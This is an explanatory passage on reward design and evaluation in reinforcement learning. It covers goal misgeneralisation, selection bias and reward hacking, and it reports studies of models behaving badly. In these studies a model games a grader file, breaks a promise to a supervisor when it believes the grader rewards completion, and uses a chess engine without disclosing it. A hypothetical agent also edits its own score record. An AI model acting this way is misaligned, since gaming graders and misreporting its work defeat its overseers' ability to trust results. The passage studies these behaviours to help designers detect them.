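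The best protection is to work with the people affected to list the outcomes that matter before training starts, and to log some measures that are not in the reward. For example, if the hardest braking on each trip gets worse as the true return improves, the designer can decide whether it matters. Comparing pairs of trajectories before training can also help. Colleagues may notice an omission if they can read the full specification, but only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave a thorough one. Another proposal is to penalise the agent's overall impact on its surroundings, which would cover outcomes nobody listed, but Knox and colleagues warn that this can cause the same problems as shaping.

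### A goal that matches the task only in training

Even with a correct true reward, an agent can learn the wrong goal. In the five-cell corridor, the goal is always at the right-hand end. An agent that has learned to go to the goal and one that has learned to go right take the same steps, so their curves are identical. If the goal moves to cell 0 and both agents start in cell 2, the agent that learned to go to the goal gets a true return of −2. The other walks to the right-hand wall and stays there, for a true return of −100.

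*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the objectives have the same optimal policies in every training situation. *Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

#### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), using a platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran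 to the end of the level.

They then found that the agent's estimates of future reward were much higher near the end of the level, and that whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, it did so all 114 times it got there, even though its estimates were highest just before the wall. The part of the network that chose actions had apparently learned to move right, while the part that estimated future reward had learned to associate reward with the wall.

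Placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but the share needed varies by task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three maze tasks, such as finding cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In two of the tasks, ordinary training failed until about 10 percent of the levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one, while in the third it failed until about 1 percent did.

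Their theory explains why the true return is such a weak warning sign. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the two goals call for different behaviour in 1 percent of training levels. An agent that perfectly pursues the wrong goal can then lose at most 0.01 in average true return, which would be hard to see on most graphs.

#### Testing where the goals differ

The designer can plot the true return on separating levels as its own curve. In CoinRun, this curve would have exposed the failure at once, but thinking of the right levels is difficult. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that went in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and collecting negative rewards, although it could observe them. An agent acting at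 random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a program to look for the levels. It estimates the agent's *regret* on each level, which is the best attainable true return minus the agent's own, and trains the agent more often where regret is high. They prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true return on any mix of the available levels, as long as the agent can observe the whole level. In practice, the method usually worked with much rarer separating levels than ordinary training could handle. It did worse in one version of a task with keys and chests, because the program had to estimate the best attainable return and did so badly. The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels.

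Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested how past training affects such choices. They trained 108 agents to find one object in a maze, or two in a set order, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. For each agent, a single score per object correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

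Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage did not reward. They did not test shaping, but their result suggests that an agent could keep a preference learned from a shaping bonus after the designer has faded the bonus to zero. The true return would look normal until the agent met a situation where that preference mattered.

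It is also hard to guess which preference an agent will form. Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape than on colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

### Choosing by true return

A designer who picks the best of many bonuses by true return is also optimising that return, so part of the winner's score is due to luck, as with saved checkpoints. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, looked for a short prompt that would stop a language model from using a chess engine in a test of its chess ability. Hoang tried 41 prompts three times each, then ran the five most promising ones ten more times each. If the model had used the engine half the time under all 41 prompts, about five prompts would still have had three runs without engine use by chance. In the new runs, the model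 never used the engine under three of the five prompts, used it once under another and used it three times under the last. Most of the improvement was therefore real, but the first three runs of each prompt couldn't have established that.

More runs reduce the luck, but they don't help if the chosen policy merely suits the test situations. Suppose a designer tries 50 bonuses and compares the resulting drivers on the same ten routes. The drivers would all be equally good on new roads, but their scores on these routes vary with a standard deviation of 4. The top scorer will look about 9 points better than it is, however many trips it makes on those routes.

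The final test therefore needs new situations, not just new episodes. Ideally, the designer sets these aside at the start and runs the test once, after choosing the reward, the settings and the checkpoint. If a bad result leads the designer to change the reward, the next version needs a new test, because the old one has influenced the design.

Selection also makes mistakes in the true reward more harmful. If the reward leaves out comfort, a designer who picks the fastest of 50 cars will probably pick one with one of the harshest rides. A final test scored with the same reward would not detect this, so the test should include another measure, such as passengers' ratings.

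### When the agent can affect the record

Suppose the corridor program keeps its step count in a file the agent can edit. The agent could pace for 96 steps, walk to the goal and then change the count to 4. Its recorded true return would be −4, the best possible.

In the coding benchmark, both curves would have shown the model succeeding if the second score had also come from the replaceable run_tests() function.

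An agent that can read how the scoring works may not need to change it. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model found a file called grader.py in its workspace and added an unrelated piece of code because the file checked for it. They picked this example by hand, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

The agent should not be able to read or edit the scoring code or the logs. The designer can also save the raw trajectories and recalculate some of the returns with a separate program. For a robot, a sensor it can't move or cover could provide an independent check.

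These measures keep the record accurate, but a model may still behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues found a case where a model, asked to choose between a user's preference and a grader's, sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. A designer could not infer from an accurate record of such good behaviour what the model would do elsewhere.

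### Does an agent pursue its reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward mainly shapes an agent by strengthening the computations that led to the reward, and that the agent need not come to pursue reward itself. On this view, the corridor agent need not want its bonuses. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's habits of recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has no obvious reason to press it, because it has never acted in order to get the button pressed.

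Turner calls an agent a *reward optimiser* only if it reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Critics often object that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but he replies that it selects equally for anything that correlates with reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, training also selects for agents that go to red objects. The CoinRun agent fits his account well, since it ran past a coin worth a reward of 10.

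His argument covers methods that adjust the policy directly, and he expected some agents to value reward as a secondary aim. *When is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even these methods can produce a network that pursues reward. If the rewarded choice occasionally switches, a network can learn to work out where the reward is and go after it, by tracking its failures and trying the other choice after, say, five in a row.

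Turner's essay acknowledges that language models complicate the question further but does not analyse them. These models learn about graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen their reasoning about both from the start.

Azarbal and coauthors found a related effect in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They had a model write programs under a prompt that encouraged hacking, removed every response that hacked, and trained the model on the rest under an ordinary prompt. The trained model hacked more, even though every outcome in its training data was correct. Half of the reasoning traces in that data mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, so training may have strengthened this focus on the tests along with the correct answers.

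A gap between the paired curves is therefore evidence about behaviour. The corridor agent can produce a gap with a small table of values and no concept of reward. Conversely, a model whose only goal is its grader's approval produces no gap as long as the grader rewards the right thing.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues designed their tests of o3 to separate these possibilities. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

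| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. This dependence is much better evidence about motive than a pair of learning curves, though it doesn't show why the model sought the grader's approval. A model might value approval in itself or want it to avoid modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

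*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can hack its reward out of habit. For example, it might always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without thinking about reward. The right remedy depends on the motive. More varied training levels would probably have helped the CoinRun agent, but they may not help with a model that aims for whatever its grader rewards, because it can earn full reward on the new levels too.

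### What counts as reward hacking?

Hoang began the search for a prompt by repeating Dean Valentine's chess experiment. Hoang told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the prompt that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one and never disclosed the engine in its final answer. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that described relying on one's own knowledge and reasoning but did not mention engines. Astra played five games with this prompt, did not use the engine in any of them and lost them all.

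Hoang concludes that the original prompt was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. A test should therefore distinguish a model that misses an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule. Five games are too few to show that engine use stopped, because a model that used the engine in 40 percent of games would have about an 8 percent chance of playing five without it. But chance can't plausibly explain a drop from 20 out of 20. In another version, which simply asked about "your own reasoning", Astra used the engine in one of ten games.

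In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a researcher can try many wordings and see which one works, while a user needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant. Not knowing this is a serious problem even if "cheating" is the wrong word for what Astra did. Ambiguity also doesn't fully explain why Astra never mentioned the engine, although a model that thought engines were allowed might have seen no need to.

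Whether Astra optimised a proxy in the original games depends on how the true reward is defined. Astra scored 19 out of 20 and did the task well if every win counts, but it scored 0 if only wins without an engine count. The designer has to choose between these definitions before the games begin, and can log both scores.

In the later games, the grading rule still mentioned only winning, yet Astra gave up wins it could have got by using the engine. This is also relevant to Turner's argument, because it is hard to explain if Astra was simply pursuing the stated score. However, Astra may have assumed that wins with an engine would no longer count.
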